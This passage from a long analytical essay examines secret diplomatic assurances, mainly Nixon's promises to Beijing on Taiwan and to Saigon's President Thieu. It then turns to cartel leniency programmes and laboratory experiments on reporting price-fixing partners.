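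American participants took longer to acknowledge the deal. *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969, the year after his assassination, describes him telling Dobrynin that the missiles would soon be gone but that there could be no quid pro quo. Sorensen had cut the passages that contradicted this account. By 1980, enough papers had been declassified for the historian Barton Bernstein to conclude that the president had made a "hedged promise". In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein could not establish what the president would have done if Khrushchev had refused to retreat. Bundy acknowledged the assurance in 1988 but maintained that the denials of a deal had usually been true "in the narrowest sense".

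At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Dobrynin complained that *Thirteen Days* understated the bargain, and Sorensen admitted that he had removed material about it from the book. Khrushchev's returned letter was published in 1992, and an English translation of Dobrynin's cable of 27 October was published in 1994.

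## Nixon's secret promises to Beijing and Saigon, 1972 to 1975

In 1972 President Richard Nixon made secret promises to two governments. He assured China, an adversary that the United States did not yet recognise, that he would loosen American ties with Taiwan. He assured South Vietnam, an ally that depended on American aid, that he would strike back if North Vietnam broke the peace agreement then under negotiation. China eventually got most of what he promised, though the most important part came two years late. South Vietnam had better proof of its promise than China did, because its president held signed letters, but it never got the air strikes and surrendered in April 1975.

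### Why an enemy might believe a private promise

In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) argues that secret assurances have sometimes led to cooperation, and even peace, between old enemies. Many theorists of international relations regard such assurances as cheap talk, meaning words that carry no penalty for the speaker, so a liar can use them as easily as an honest leader. In her explanation, a leader who expects opponents at home to attack a conciliatory policy has a reason to pursue it in secret. Once he gives the enemy a private assurance, the enemy can reveal it and leave those opponents to punish him. Because he has taken that risk, the enemy has some reason to believe him.

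Yarhi-Milo argues that a leader who negotiates in secret gives the enemy the power to expose him, which creates an "autonomous risk", one that he no longer controls. This risk can make him more believable in two ways. He may keep his promise because he fears that the enemy will publish it. He may also show that he cares about better relations by accepting the risk. The risk of a leak that neither side wants can support only the second of these, the inference about his motives, because it weakens enforcement.

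Taking a risk shows good intentions only if a dishonest leader would have refused to take it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) gives the general rule that a believable signal must leave a dishonest sender worse off, though not necessarily an honest one. A president who wanted a famous summit before an election might accept the risk of exposure without intending to keep his promises.

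### What Nixon told Zhou Enlai

In 1972 the United States still recognised Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan as the government of all China, had a treaty to defend it, and kept troops on the island. Many conservatives in Nixon's Republican Party were devoted to Chiang. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2023), Nixon sent Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to Taipei in October 1971 with warm assurances of support. Ten days later Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was in Beijing.

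In Beijing on 22 February 1972, Nixon gave the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, five principles on Taiwan and described his plans for the American troops there. The National Security Archive has published the American record of their talks. The table compares Nixon's main assurances with what happened.

| Nixon's private assurance | What happened |
|---|---|
| Taiwan is part of China, and American officials will stop calling its status undetermined | Officials generally avoided the phrase, but Washington never publicly accepted that Taiwan was part of China. In 1982 it told Taiwan that its position on sovereignty had not changed |
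| The United States will not support a Taiwanese independence movement | Washington kept this promise |
| It will discourage Japan from moving into Taiwan | Japan recognised Beijing in September 1972, so the question hardly arose |
| About two-thirds of the troops will leave as the Vietnam War winds down, and the rest as the Taiwan dispute moves towards a peaceful settlement | The last troops left in 1979 |
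| Nixon will seek normal relations, which he hopes to complete in his second term | President Jimmy Carter established them on 1 January 1979 |

The two governments kept the plainest of these statements out of the communiqué issued at the end of the visit, in which the United States only acknowledged, and did not challenge, the view of Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait that the island was part of China. Kulacki (2020), in *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China*, calls the omission intentional and blames it for a lasting misunderstanding of American policy. When Zhou pressed Kissinger on wording, Kissinger answered, "Let me separate what we can say and what our policy is." Zhou accepted the distinction, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Diplomatic Subterfuge That Led to the Dangerous Standoff Over Taiwan Today*.

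Nixon also insisted he could not make a "secret deal". The Diplomat's *What Did Nixon Promise China About Taiwan* (2022) concludes that he nevertheless came close to pledging to settle the Taiwan question if China was patient and he won re-election that November. The disclaimer gave him something truthful to tell Congress, but it also showed Zhou whom Nixon feared and when exposure would hurt him most.

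Those critics would have readily believed a disclosure. After the trip, an unnamed conservative senator told The New York Times that Nixon was too good a horse trader to have given way on Taiwan for nothing, so "there must be some arrangements we are not aware of". China Business Intelligence, which quotes the remark, adds that Nixon's taping system later recorded him and Kissinger discussing their assurances to Zhou. Even so, Beijing may have had only modest leverage over Nixon. He won 49 of the 50 states in November, and conservatives angry about Taiwan would hardly have preferred his Democratic opponent, George McGovern.

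Chinese leaders acted as if they believed Nixon's private assurances. On 24 February Zhou told Nixon that each side would state its own position in the communiqué, but that anyone with "profound understanding" would see the common ground. Zhou would have had little reason to accept so vague a text if he had thought the assurances worthless. In 1973 China opened a liaison office in Washington, although Taiwan still had an embassy there.

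But China also feared the Soviet Union, whose troops it had fought on their common border in 1969. Nixon and Kissinger gave Chinese leaders secret briefings on the Soviet forces facing them, which were useful whatever happened to Taiwan. Beijing therefore had reason to work with Washington even if it only half believed the assurances. Yoder points out that a government often cannot tell which issue motivates another's friendly gesture. Nixon may have conceded so much on Taiwan because he wanted help over Vietnam and against Moscow, a motive Beijing could accept as long as it lasted.

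### Why Beijing did not publish

Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal in August 1974 without establishing diplomatic relations with China, and his successor, Gerald Ford, did not establish them either. China could have released its record of the 1972 conversations at any time in those years but did not.

Beijing would have had trouble saying exactly when Nixon broke his word. He had signed no timetable, American troops were leaving Taiwan, and the liaison offices were working. He had also been out of office for more than two years by January 1977, when his second term would have ended.

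Publishing Nixon's promise about Taiwan would also have helped Taiwan's American supporters, who opposed what China wanted. They were the audience that could punish Nixon, but they disliked the promise more than they would have disliked a breach, and they could also stop it from being kept. If Beijing had revealed the promise in 1976, while Reagan was challenging Ford for the Republican nomination, Ford would have found it harder to carry out.

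China had other things to lose from disclosure. Moscow would have welcomed a public quarrel between Beijing and Washington, and no later president would have spoken as freely to Chinese leaders. Zhou also feared that hardliners in his own party would attack him for even talking to the imperialists, according to New Lines Magazine.

The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker writes that Nixon and Kissinger involved as few staff as possible in their China policy and had little analysis to draw on. An assurance known to so few people could easily have been lost when they left office, but Kissinger remained secretary of state under Ford until January 1977. Carter had made no promises to China in 1972, but he completed normalisation because he wanted a partner against the Soviet Union. Congress responded by passing the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which said the United States would continue to supply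 the island with defensive arms.

Beijing's silence therefore fits Yarhi-Milo's theory, since a state need not disclose a secret promise while the threat of disclosure is working, but it fits equally well if there was no threat. American and Chinese interests aligned throughout, which is enough to explain why three presidents moved, at different speeds, in the direction Nixon had described.

### Oslo and the limits of two cases

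Yarhi-Milo's other case is the secret negotiation in 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Until that January, Israeli law had forbidden Israelis to meet PLO members. Two Israeli academics opened the talks in Norway, which allowed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin's government to deny any part in them. In May the government sent Uri Savir, the director-general of its foreign ministry. According to Yarhi-Milo's theory, sending him should have made Israel's assurances more believable, because the PLO could now show Rabin's opponents that his officials were negotiating with it. The talks produced the first Oslo Accord, which the two sides signed in Washington that September.

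The Oslo talks stayed secret for only months, and the main promises then became public. Israel's parliament debated them, and foreign governments backed them with money. Oslo is therefore a useful example of how secret talks can build enough trust for an open agreement, but it is little help in judging whether anyone can enforce a promise that stays secret for years.

Both of Yarhi-Milo's cases ended in agreement. A harder test would include enemies who disbelieved a secret assurance, and leaders who faced little opposition at home, whose private assurances should be less credible if she is right. The recipients also had other reasons to cooperate: China feared Moscow, and the PLO had lost much of its money from the Gulf states after siding with Iraq in 1990. The two cases make the mechanism plausible, but they cannot show how often it works or how much it adds to such reasons.

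Unlike the other two cases, Nixon's dealings with Saigon include a broken promise that the recipient then revealed, although Saigon was an ally.

### The letters to Thieu

In October 1972 Kissinger and North Vietnamese negotiators agreed on a draft that provided for a ceasefire, the withdrawal of the remaining American troops and the return of prisoners. It also let well over 100,000 North Vietnamese soldiers stay in the South. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected it, and Nixon tried to change his mind by letter. *Vietnam*, a folder of this correspondence at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, contains six letters from October to December.

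Nixon alternated promises to Thieu with threats. On 14 November he gave Thieu his "absolute assurance" that he intended to take "swift and severe retaliatory action" if Hanoi broke the agreement. He added that he could do this effectively only if he had public support and Saigon did not appear to be the obstacle to peace. In a letter of 17 December, he said he would go ahead without Thieu if necessary (Nixon 1972, *Text of Letter from President Nixon to President Thieu*). He was about to bomb North Vietnam heavily, and told Thieu the raids would also show what he was prepared to do if Hanoi violated the agreement.

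Nixon (1973) made his strongest promise on 5 January, in *Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu*. He offered continued aid and promised to "respond with full force" to North Vietnamese violations if Thieu joined him. Thieu still held out. Later that month, in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger sent the American ambassador another letter for Thieu, demanded an answer by noon on Sunday, and told the ambassador to edit any sentence that seemed particularly offensive. Thieu gave in, and the parties signed the agreement in Paris on 27 January.

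Nguyen Tien Hung, an economist who advised Thieu, later wrote about the letters with the journalist Jerrold Schecter in *The Palace File*. *The Other Paris Accords* (Your Viet Books, 2015), a reprint of a review by the historian George Kahin, quotes their claim that Thieu regarded Nixon's private promises as the real agreement. If so, Thieu took a large risk by relying on loosely worded letters. Nixon had stated what he intended to do, but not which violations would count, how long the promise would last, or what would happen if Congress objected.

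### What Congress knew and did in 1973

*Promises, Promises*, the diplomat Richard Holbrooke's review of the same book in The New Republic, says that Congress and most of the public would have repudiated the commitment. The White House guarded the letters so closely that even James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973 and might have had to order the bombing, did not know about them. Holbrooke reports that Schlesinger still found this astonishing and appalling years later.

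Congress knew more about the policy than about the letters. Nixon said at a press conference in March 1973 that Hanoi should not lightly disregard his warnings, and other officials refused to rule out more bombing. The White House's *News Conference #200* (1975) records an exchange at a Senate hearing on 2 April, when someone asked Elliot Richardson, then defence secretary, about reports that Thieu claimed to have an agreement for American aircraft to return if the North attacked. Richardson said he would not want to add to or subtract from anything Thieu had said. Thieu had hinted at the promise in public within ten weeks of the Paris agreement, but he had shown nobody the proof. Senators did not learn that Nixon had put the promise in writing to obtain Thieu's consent.

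That summer Congress cut off money for American combat anywhere in Indochina from 15 August. According to Holbrooke, Ford, then the House Republican leader, proposed the ban, and Nixon accepted it. Alexander Haig, one of Nixon's closest aides, had urged him in vain to limit it to Cambodia and Laos. In November Congress overrode Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution, which required a president to end any military action within about 60 days unless Congress approved it.

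Nixon's sincerity is still disputed. An essay in the Los Angeles Times (2003) argues that he would have sent the bombers if Watergate had not destroyed his authority, because he and Kissinger had expected to rally the public once American prisoners were home. Holbrooke thinks it far more likely that they wanted only a "decent interval" between the agreement and a communist victory. The answer matters little for a disclosure threat after August 1973, because Nixon no longer had the legal power to bomb and no threat could restore it.

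Saigon could not rely on a public promise either. Kissinger had publicly committed the United States to replacing South Vietnam's weapons piece for piece, as the Paris agreement allowed. Time's *Seeking the Last Exit from Viet Nam* reported in April 1975 that Congress had appropriated $4.9 billion in military aid since fiscal 1973, but that the United States had not kept up piece-for-piece replacement.

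### The letters come out

By April 1975 a North Vietnamese offensive was destroying Thieu's army. Senator Henry Jackson charged that Washington had made secret agreements with Saigon. Ron Nessen, Ford's press secretary, conceded that Nixon and Thieu had exchanged private letters, but insisted that Nixon had also said publicly everything he promised privately. Thieu declared that the United States had broken a pledge to "react vigorously". His former foreign minister, Tran Van Lam, told Time that he had kept a photocopy of a letter from November 1972, and described its contents.

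Thieu still did not publish the letters. Kahin writes that even after the offensive had begun, Thieu feared antagonising Nixon and Ford by releasing them to Congress and the American public. Instead he sent Hung to Washington with photocopies of 31 letters from the two presidents. Holbrooke says that Hung was to use them to plead for emergency aid, while the Kirkus review of *The Palace File* says that he took them out of Saigon for safekeeping. He could have done so for both reasons, and neither required publishing the letters.

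Thieu resigned on 21 April. On 30 April, the day South Vietnam surrendered, Hung released two of the letters in full in Washington and quoted from others. Nessen told reporters that evening that they appeared to be genuine. Unlike Gabon in the dispute over its boundary convention, Hung had an opponent who accepted his documents, but this did not help him. Nessen called the matter irrelevant because the war was over and Congress had banned military action in 1973. When reporters asked whether "full force" meant the same as "vigorous reaction", he said the words differed but the substance did not. Reporters also noticed that the earliest public statement he could cite came from 28 January 1973, after Thieu had agreed to sign.

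Senator James Abourezk, who chaired a subcommittee on the separation of powers, asked for the correspondence, and Ford refused on 27 May. His reply is in *Nixon*, a Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library folder of requests for access to Nixon's papers. Ford argued that heads of government must be able to write to one another in confidence, even though two of the letters were already public. He also said that neither his administration nor Nixon's had ever treated them as "a contractual agreement binding upon the U.S. Government". Another White House reply called the exchanges "unilateral statements of policy and intention". The disclosure brought Ford some awkward questions and letters from senators, but no serious penalty.

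### Why a dependent client held back

Disclosing Nixon's promises would have embarrassed the people Thieu depended on for his survival. Nixon had warned him on 29 October 1972 that public disagreement would destroy the basis of American support, and that Congress would inevitably cut off funds if it saw Saigon as the obstacle to peace. Kahin adds that Nixon clearly threatened to end economic aid if Thieu refused to sign. In the simple model's terms, the harm from retaliation was enormous, and Washington could inflict it just by reducing its support.

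According to Kahin, Thieu also worried constantly that Washington might support his overthrow if he displeased it. He had helped to overthrow an earlier South Vietnamese president, Ngo Dinh Diem, in a US-supported coup in 1963.

Another reason, according to Holbrooke, is that Thieu had to believe Nixon. Without the letters he had no way to counter the North Vietnamese troops in his country, so he persuaded himself that he and Nixon had a personal bond and that the Americans were deceiving only Hanoi. A client who still expects rescue has no reason to threaten the rescuer, and by the time he gives up hope, the threat may have lost most of its value.

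Kahin accepts the book's judgement that keeping the letters back was a major mistake. But it is hard to find a date when publication would clearly have helped. In early 1973 Nixon was still able to bomb, and publishing the letters might only have led Congress to forbid it sooner. After August 1973 he could not bomb lawfully, and a year later he was out of office. In the spring of 1975 Thieu had much less to lose, but Ford was asking Congress for $722 million in emergency military aid, and Thieu may have feared hurting the request's chances. Publication might conceivably have shamed a few members into voting for the money, but it might equally have reminded others that Nixon had deceived them.

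Nixon's dealings with Hanoi suggest that independence from American aid would not have been enough for Saigon to enforce his promises. While he was promising to defend the South, he also secretly offered the North $3.25 billion for reconstruction, which the United States never paid. After the war Hanoi had no American aid to lose, so it invoked the offer openly and demanded the money. But the Americans who heard about the promise did not want it kept, and in 1977 the House of Representatives voted to forbid any such payment.

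### Why exposure did not bind the next government

The prospect of a change of government is enough to weaken a disclosure threat. Suppose the prime minister of Arda would lose 40 from exposure while in office but only 10 after leaving, and has a 60% chance of leaving before the secret comes out. His average loss from exposure is then 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 22. With the other figures of the starting case, a breach adds only 0.8 × (0.6 × 22 − 0.1 × 22) = 8.8 to his expected loss. That is less than the 10 he gains, so he breaks his promise.

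A successor may lose nothing if the letter is disclosed, since he can blame it on the man who signed it. Ford's press secretary, Ron Nessen, replied "I work for the other guy" when a reporter asked whether he would like Nixon to explain what he had meant by "full force".

Ford could not disown every assurance to Saigon, because he had made some himself. He wrote to Thieu on 10 August 1974, the day after taking office, and repeated that American support would continue, according to a State Department memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Letter for President Ford from Vietnamese President Thieu* (1974). Kahin calls Ford's private assurances somewhat less explicit than Nixon's. Ford kept to them to the extent of asking Congress for money, but he could not appropriate it himself.

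Congress controlled both the money and the permission to bomb, and it had made no promise to Thieu, so the letters gave its members no reason to feel they had broken their word. The letters did prove that Nixon had tried to commit the country without consulting Congress. Belmar would be in the same position as Saigon if Arda's parliament owned the radar station and had never heard of the prime minister's letter.

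South Vietnam might have fallen even if the United States had kept its written promises. Hung and Schecter argue that keeping them could have saved the country. Kahin and Holbrooke both reject this, pointing to a corrupt and ineffective government in Saigon and to Hanoi's willingness to keep fighting at any cost.

### From belief to performance

Thieu believed Nixon without having a usable threat against him, and Beijing may have done the same. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) offer a different account of how governments come to believe one another, using a formal model to argue that a friendly public attitude can be convincing in itself. A government that acts friendly while secretly planning to exploit its partner must monitor its officials and restrict what they tell one another, which makes its policy worse. If hiding such plans is difficult, a lack of visible hostility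 is good evidence of benign intentions. Their example is Germany's attempt to reassure other powers in July 1914.

Their model implies that Nixon's secrecy should have worried Beijing, because a president who can hide a new China policy from most of his own government could hide a hostile one too. Yarhi-Milo's theory instead implies that the secrecy showed Beijing he had something to lose. The signs that China could check, such as departing troops and careful official language, were probably safer evidence than either inference.

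Yoder and Spaniel's point about the drawbacks of concealment also applies to carrying out a secret promise. Nixon hid his promise to Saigon from Schlesinger, the defence secretary who might have had to carry it out, so Schlesinger could neither plan for it nor defend it before Congress. In 1962, by contrast, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara knew he had to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

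Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on tied hands, argues that states avoid giving up their freedom to back down from threats because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and that they make flexible commitments instead. Many scholars since Schelling have described states as giving up this freedom to make their threats believable, for example by signing alliance treaties or stationing small groups of troops whose deaths would draw them into a war.

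Nixon's letters fit this description well. He could have sought a treaty, which the Senate would have had to approve, or left some troops behind. Instead he withdrew the last American combat troops in March 1973 and gave Thieu statements of intention that Ford's White House could later describe as unilateral. The promises to Beijing support Reiter's argument less well, because it concerns promises to fight. Nixon promised China that he would withdraw troops and change his diplomacy, which carried less risk of an unwanted war. But here too he avoided a signed commitment and kept the right to deny a deal. Yarhi-Milo could reply that a leader who wants to keep his freedom may still lose some of it once another government knows his secret. But Thieu could not risk using what he knew, so Nixon lost very little freedom to him.

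Even when the recipient believes a promise, keeping it requires someone with the power, money and will to act when the time comes. Kennedy's promise about the Turkish missiles was easy to keep because it required a single action within about six months, which his own administration could arrange. Nixon promised Thieu an indefinite series of air strikes that depended on Congress, which he had not told about the promise.

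## Price-fixing cartels and the threat to report

Thieu could prove what Nixon had promised him, but publishing the letters would have endangered his own government. A company in a price-fixing cartel once had a similar problem, because if it reported a partner that had cheated on the agreement, the authorities would punish them both. Leniency programmes spare the first member to report from punishment. Governments adopted these programmes to break cartels, but economists have shown that they can also give a member a believable threat against a partner that cheats.

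### Price wars in place of courts

The members of a cartel agree to charge high prices, divide up customers or take turns winning contracts. Because the agreement is illegal, they cannot sue a member for breaking it. *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* (Spagnolo, 2008), a survey of the economics of leniency programmes, draws on the economist George Stigler's 1964 argument that each member can profit by secretly offering customers a lower price. A cartel therefore lasts only if its members can detect such cheating and respond by cutting their own prices.

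The threat of a price war can deter a firm from cheating on a cartel. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), a laboratory experiment, two "firms" each earned 180 points a round if both charged the most profitable cartel price, and 100 if they competed. A firm that undercut the cartel price in the most profitable way earned 296, a gain of 116 points, and left its partner with 20. If the partner then charges the competitive price for good, the cheat loses 80 points in every later round. With an 85% chance of each further round, the expected loss is about 453 points, so keeping the agreement earns more than cheating.

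A threat to start a price war is more believable than most threats to publish a secret, because a firm whose partner is undercutting it usually wants to cut its own price anyway. But threatening a price war works only if the firms will keep competing. It does little for a company that has paid a rival to stay out of a single large tender if the rival bids anyway.

### What the law offers a member that reports

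The US Department of Justice introduced a leniency policy for cartels in 1978, but it left officials so much discretion that very few companies applied. In 1993 the department made full protection automatic for the first company to report a cartel that nobody was yet investigating. Applications then rose more than tenfold, according to Spagnolo, and the European Union and many other jurisdictions introduced similar programmes. The table sets out the American policy as revised in April 2022, the European Commission's 2006 notice, and the rules on damages.

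| Position | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First company to report, before an investigation | No prosecution of the company or of employees who cooperate | No fine |
| First company to report, after an investigation has begun | Can still escape prosecution if the department lacks the evidence to convict | Can still escape a fine if the Commission lacks the evidence to prove the cartel |
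| Later reporters | Can plead guilty and bargain for a lower fine | 30–50% off for the first to add significant evidence, 20–30% for the second and up to 20% for the rest |
| Silent members | Company fines of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more; up to ten years in prison for individuals | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Customers' claims against the first reporter | Actual damages on its own sales, if it helps the claimants | Full compensation to its own direct and indirect customers, and to others who cannot recover their losses from the remaining members |

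The first reporter must also hand over its evidence and cooperate until the case ends. A company that coerced others into the cartel cannot obtain full protection in either system, and the American policy also excludes a clear ringleader. Since 2022 the American policy has required a company to report promptly after discovering the offence. This affects disclosure threats because a company may no longer qualify for leniency if its lawyers have known about the cartel for years and kept quiet to retain a hold over its partners.

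A company that is immune from fines still owes its customers compensation. In the United States, each of the other members is liable for three times the damage that the whole cartel caused, so the limit on the first reporter's liability is a large concession. In Europe, companies that report a cartel can still face very large claims. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues give the example of Lufthansa, which reported an air-cargo cartel and escaped any fine. Soon afterwards, the German railway company Deutsche Bahn sued it for €1.76 billion. They ask whether Lufthansa would have reported the cartel if it had expected the lawsuit.

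### How leniency breaks cartels

Leniency lets a firm undercut its cartel partners and report the cartel at the same time, so it keeps the extra profit and avoids the fine it would otherwise risk for having belonged to the cartel. Spagnolo calls this the "protection from fines" effect.

In another version of their paper, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009) give a formula for this choice under each legal regime. The table applies these formulas to the payoffs above, assuming a fine of 200 points, a 10% chance in each round that the authority finds the cartel without a report, and permanently competitive prices after anyone cheats. In the last two rows, whoever cheats also reports the cartel.

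| Legal regime | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of cheating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 1,200 | 863 | 337 |
| Fines without leniency | 1,067 | 778 | 289 |
| Immunity for a sole reporter | 1,067 | 863 | 204 |
| Immunity plus the partner's fine as a reward | 1,067 | 1,063 | 4 |

In this example, the firms still do better by keeping the agreement, even with a reward, provided each trusts the other. But leniency also increases a firm's loss if it trusts a partner that cheats. If the partner undercuts it and reports, the firm earns 20 points in that round and then pays a fine of 200. Spagnolo argues that this makes it riskier to remain in a cartel, especially if only the first reporter escapes punishment. A member may then report even when nobody has cheated, because it fears that another will report first. American officials say that this fear sets off races to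 report.

A company may also report a cartel to harm its competitors. In a 2001 model by the economists Ellis and Wilson, which Spagnolo summarises, fines and prison sentences weaken the reporting company's rivals, giving it an advantage after the cartel collapses. Firms foresee this, so some cartels never form.

An influential early model by Motta and Polo left out these temptations because it assumed that a firm that had undercut its partners could neither report the cartel nor be convicted for it. In the model, leniency therefore helped mainly after an investigation had begun, by making prosecution cheaper and leaving the authority more money to look for other cartels.

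*Divide et Impera* (Spagnolo 2004) distinguishes "moderate" programmes, which only reduce or cancel the fine of a company that reports its cartel, from "courageous" ones, which pay the first company to report with money from the other members' fines. The American and European programmes are moderate. In his model, a courageous programme with high enough fines deters every cartel without any inspections. The reward must not exceed the other members' fines, or companies could form cartels and take turns reporting them for profit.

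### How leniency can enforce a bargain

Many early models also assumed that evidence of a cartel vanished after one period, so a cheated member had nothing left to report. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, instead gave wrongdoers lasting evidence. They studied one-off illegal exchanges in which one party must deliver first, such as a bribe for an official favour. The parties can create proof of their bargain, for example by signing a note, which each can then threaten to disclose if the other cheats. The proof makes them easier to convict, but it may also allow them to trust each other.

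Two hypothetical builders, Alder and Birch, could both bid for a public contract. If Birch stays out, Alder makes an extra profit of €100,000. If both bid, competition leaves neither with any extra profit. Alder offers Birch €40,000 in advance to stay out, and they sign a note. The authority has a 20% chance of finding the note unaided. If it does, it confiscates any illegal gains and fines each company €50,000.

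If both keep the bargain, Alder expects to gain 0.8 × 100 − 40 − 0.2 × 50 = 30, in thousands of euros, and Birch expects to gain 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 50 = 22. Both would gain from the deal, but once Birch has the money, it has no reason to stay out of the bidding. The model assumes that a party with nothing to gain from an illegal act prefers to obey the law, so Birch keeps the money and bids.

Alder can respond only by reporting. It has lost its €40,000 either way, so it compares the fine it would pay as a reporter with its expected fine if it stays silent, which is 0.2 × 50 = 10.

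| Treatment of the first reporter | Alder's result if it reports | Does Birch believe the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine | −50 | No |
| Half the fine | −25 | No |
| A tenth of the fine | −5 | Yes |
| Immunity | 0 | Yes |
| Reward of 50 | +50 | Yes, but Birch would report first |

Under immunity, Birch would lose the payment and pay a fine of 50 if it broke its word. If Birch reported the deal, it would avoid the fine but still lose the payment, leaving it with nothing. Birch does best by staying out of the tender, which earns it 22. If Birch complies, Alder has no reason to report the deal, because Alder would lose its extra profit. Leniency therefore makes both Alder's threat to report and its promise of silence believable.

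A reward of 50 for reporting, paid out of Alder's fine, prevents the bargain. Birch would take the €40,000 and report at once, because 50 is more than the 22 it expects from keeping its word. Alder would pay at most 70, and even then Birch would expect only 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 50 = 46 from keeping its word, which is less than the reward. Alder foresees this and makes no offer.

Buccirossi and Spagnolo show that moderate leniency can enforce such a bargain whenever it reduces either party's fine to no more than that party would expect to pay if nobody reported. In the example, this requires a reduction of at least 80%. Only one party's fine needs to fall this far, because the two can choose who delivers first. Paying in instalments does not help if the bargain fails both with full payment in advance and with full payment afterwards.

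A programme can avoid this side effect by keeping both parties' reduced fines above that level, but few members of long-running cartels would then report. The alternative is to offer at least one party a reward larger than the most it could expect from the bargain. Buccirossi and Spagnolo prefer rewards, though they concede that many people find it immoral to pay wrongdoers and that a badly designed scheme could encourage false reports.

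A high leak risk weakens the threat in the simple model. In Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model, it can also strengthen the threat, because a holder that expects the authority to find the evidence anyway loses less by reporting.

Private damages can remove the threat again by making it more expensive to report than to stay silent. Alder would owe the public body nothing if Birch's bid had kept the price down, but a member of an old cartel may have overcharged its customers for years. Suppose its expected fine is 10 if it stays silent, and it would owe 30 in damages if anyone exposed the cartel. At a 20% chance of exposure, silence costs it 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 on average, while reporting costs it 30 even with immunity from the fine.

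The threat also depends on evidence that the parties may prefer not to create. Competition Policy International (2019) asked whether leniency programmes would remain effective if cartels left no "paper trail". But some companies have a reason to keep records, because they may need to convince their partners that they have not cheated.

### Who reports first?

A firm that cheats on a price-fixing cartel can defeat the threat of disclosure by reporting first. It can secretly undercut its partners and claim immunity before they notice, after which they can no longer punish it by revealing the cartel.

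Spagnolo notes that American and European procurement rules required a public body to repeat a tender if it discovered bid rigging. A bidder that broke the agreement and reported it would therefore lose the contract it had just won. In his model of such tenders, leniency can hold a bidding ring together even if its members meet only once. The effect tends not to appear in ordinary markets with many small buyers, because a cheating firm can undercut its partners by just a little, leaving them enough cartel profit that they prefer not to report.

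Ellis and Wilson concluded more broadly that leniency makes the cartels that still form more stable, and these are also the cartels that do the most harm. In their model, members report the cartel if anyone cheats, which adds a fine to the usual price war. But Spagnolo points out that the model treats undercutting and reporting as separate choices, although a cheat does best by doing both. It is unclear how much of the result would hold if the model allowed this.

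Leniency can also support repeated illegal exchanges between the same parties. Buccirossi and Spagnolo argue that a party that cheats and expects its victim to report does best to report first, but must then give up the money it has just taken. Cheating therefore becomes less profitable, while the cheat still loses the same future business. They add that leniency may be a cheaper substitute for criminal enforcers such as the Mafia, which once kept Sicilian cartels together.

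### Cartels in the laboratory

Nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden, so economists have created small ones in laboratories. In an early experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, three participants could discuss prices before a single round of trading. The fine for price-fixing was a tenth of a firm's revenue. Bigoni and colleagues explain that a firm that lost all its customers to a cheat had no revenue, so it could report the cartel without paying anything. Leniency led to fewer cartels, but prices were higher with antitrust enforcement than without it. Contrary to theory, rewards for reporting did not deter more cartels than leniency did.

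In *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) kept the same groups of three together for many rounds. Under leniency, participants formed fewer cartels, and those cartels were less successful at raising prices and collapsed sooner. However, the experiment left out a cheat's best move, because participants could not combine a price cut with a secret report.

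Bigoni and colleagues added that move in an experiment with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome in 2007. Participants were paired for an uncertain number of rounds. In each round, partners could agree to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel, and then set their prices in secret. They could report the cartel before seeing each other's prices, which let a cheat seek protection, and again afterwards, which let a victim punish the cheat. The table compares the four main regimes.

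| Result | No enforcement | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs outside a cartel that formed one in a given round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Pairs with a cartel in an average round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cheats that also reported secretly | n/a | 0.2% | 70% | 91% |
| Victims that reported after seeing the cheat's price, if the cheat had not | n/a | 29% | 48% | 33% |
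| Average price compared with no enforcement | n/a | Higher | Not lower | Down to competitive level |

Under fines only, a victim who reported paid the full fine of 200 points, worth €1. A victim who stayed silent could expect to pay about 85 points if the pair never colluded again. A player who cared only about money would have stayed silent, but 29% of victims reported. The researchers describe two more tests in the 2009 version. When they removed the option to report, fines no longer raised cartel prices. When they gave participants a new partner in every round, victims used costly reports even more, although they could not expect to benefit from them later. The researchers concluded that people were willing to pay to punish a cheat, and that this helped cartels keep prices high.

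Leniency made reporting free, but victims' reports did not become the main punishment. Most cheats reported first, and about half of the victims who could still report did not. Bigoni and colleagues suggest these victims feared ruining future cooperation. The cartels that survived under leniency were still more stable than those without any enforcement. The researchers think participants expected especially low prices after a betrayal that included a report. After such a betrayal, pairs almost never formed a cartel again, whereas under fines without leniency, close to 40% of convicted cartels re-formed immediately.

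These results support the prediction that leniency encourages cheats to report, but give less support to the idea that leniency helps victims threaten cheats. However, participants could exchange only proposed prices, so they could not say, "If you undercut me, I will report you." Later experiments, including those in *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust* and *The Leniency Rule Revisited* (Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen, 2021), let participants communicate more freely.

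There is also some laboratory evidence on bribery, the main example in Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model. Buckenmaier, Dimant and Mittone found that leniency made participants less likely to collude and accept bribes, and found no evidence that it encouraged them to offer more bribes. If leniency had mainly helped bribers enforce their bargains, offering bribes should have become more attractive.

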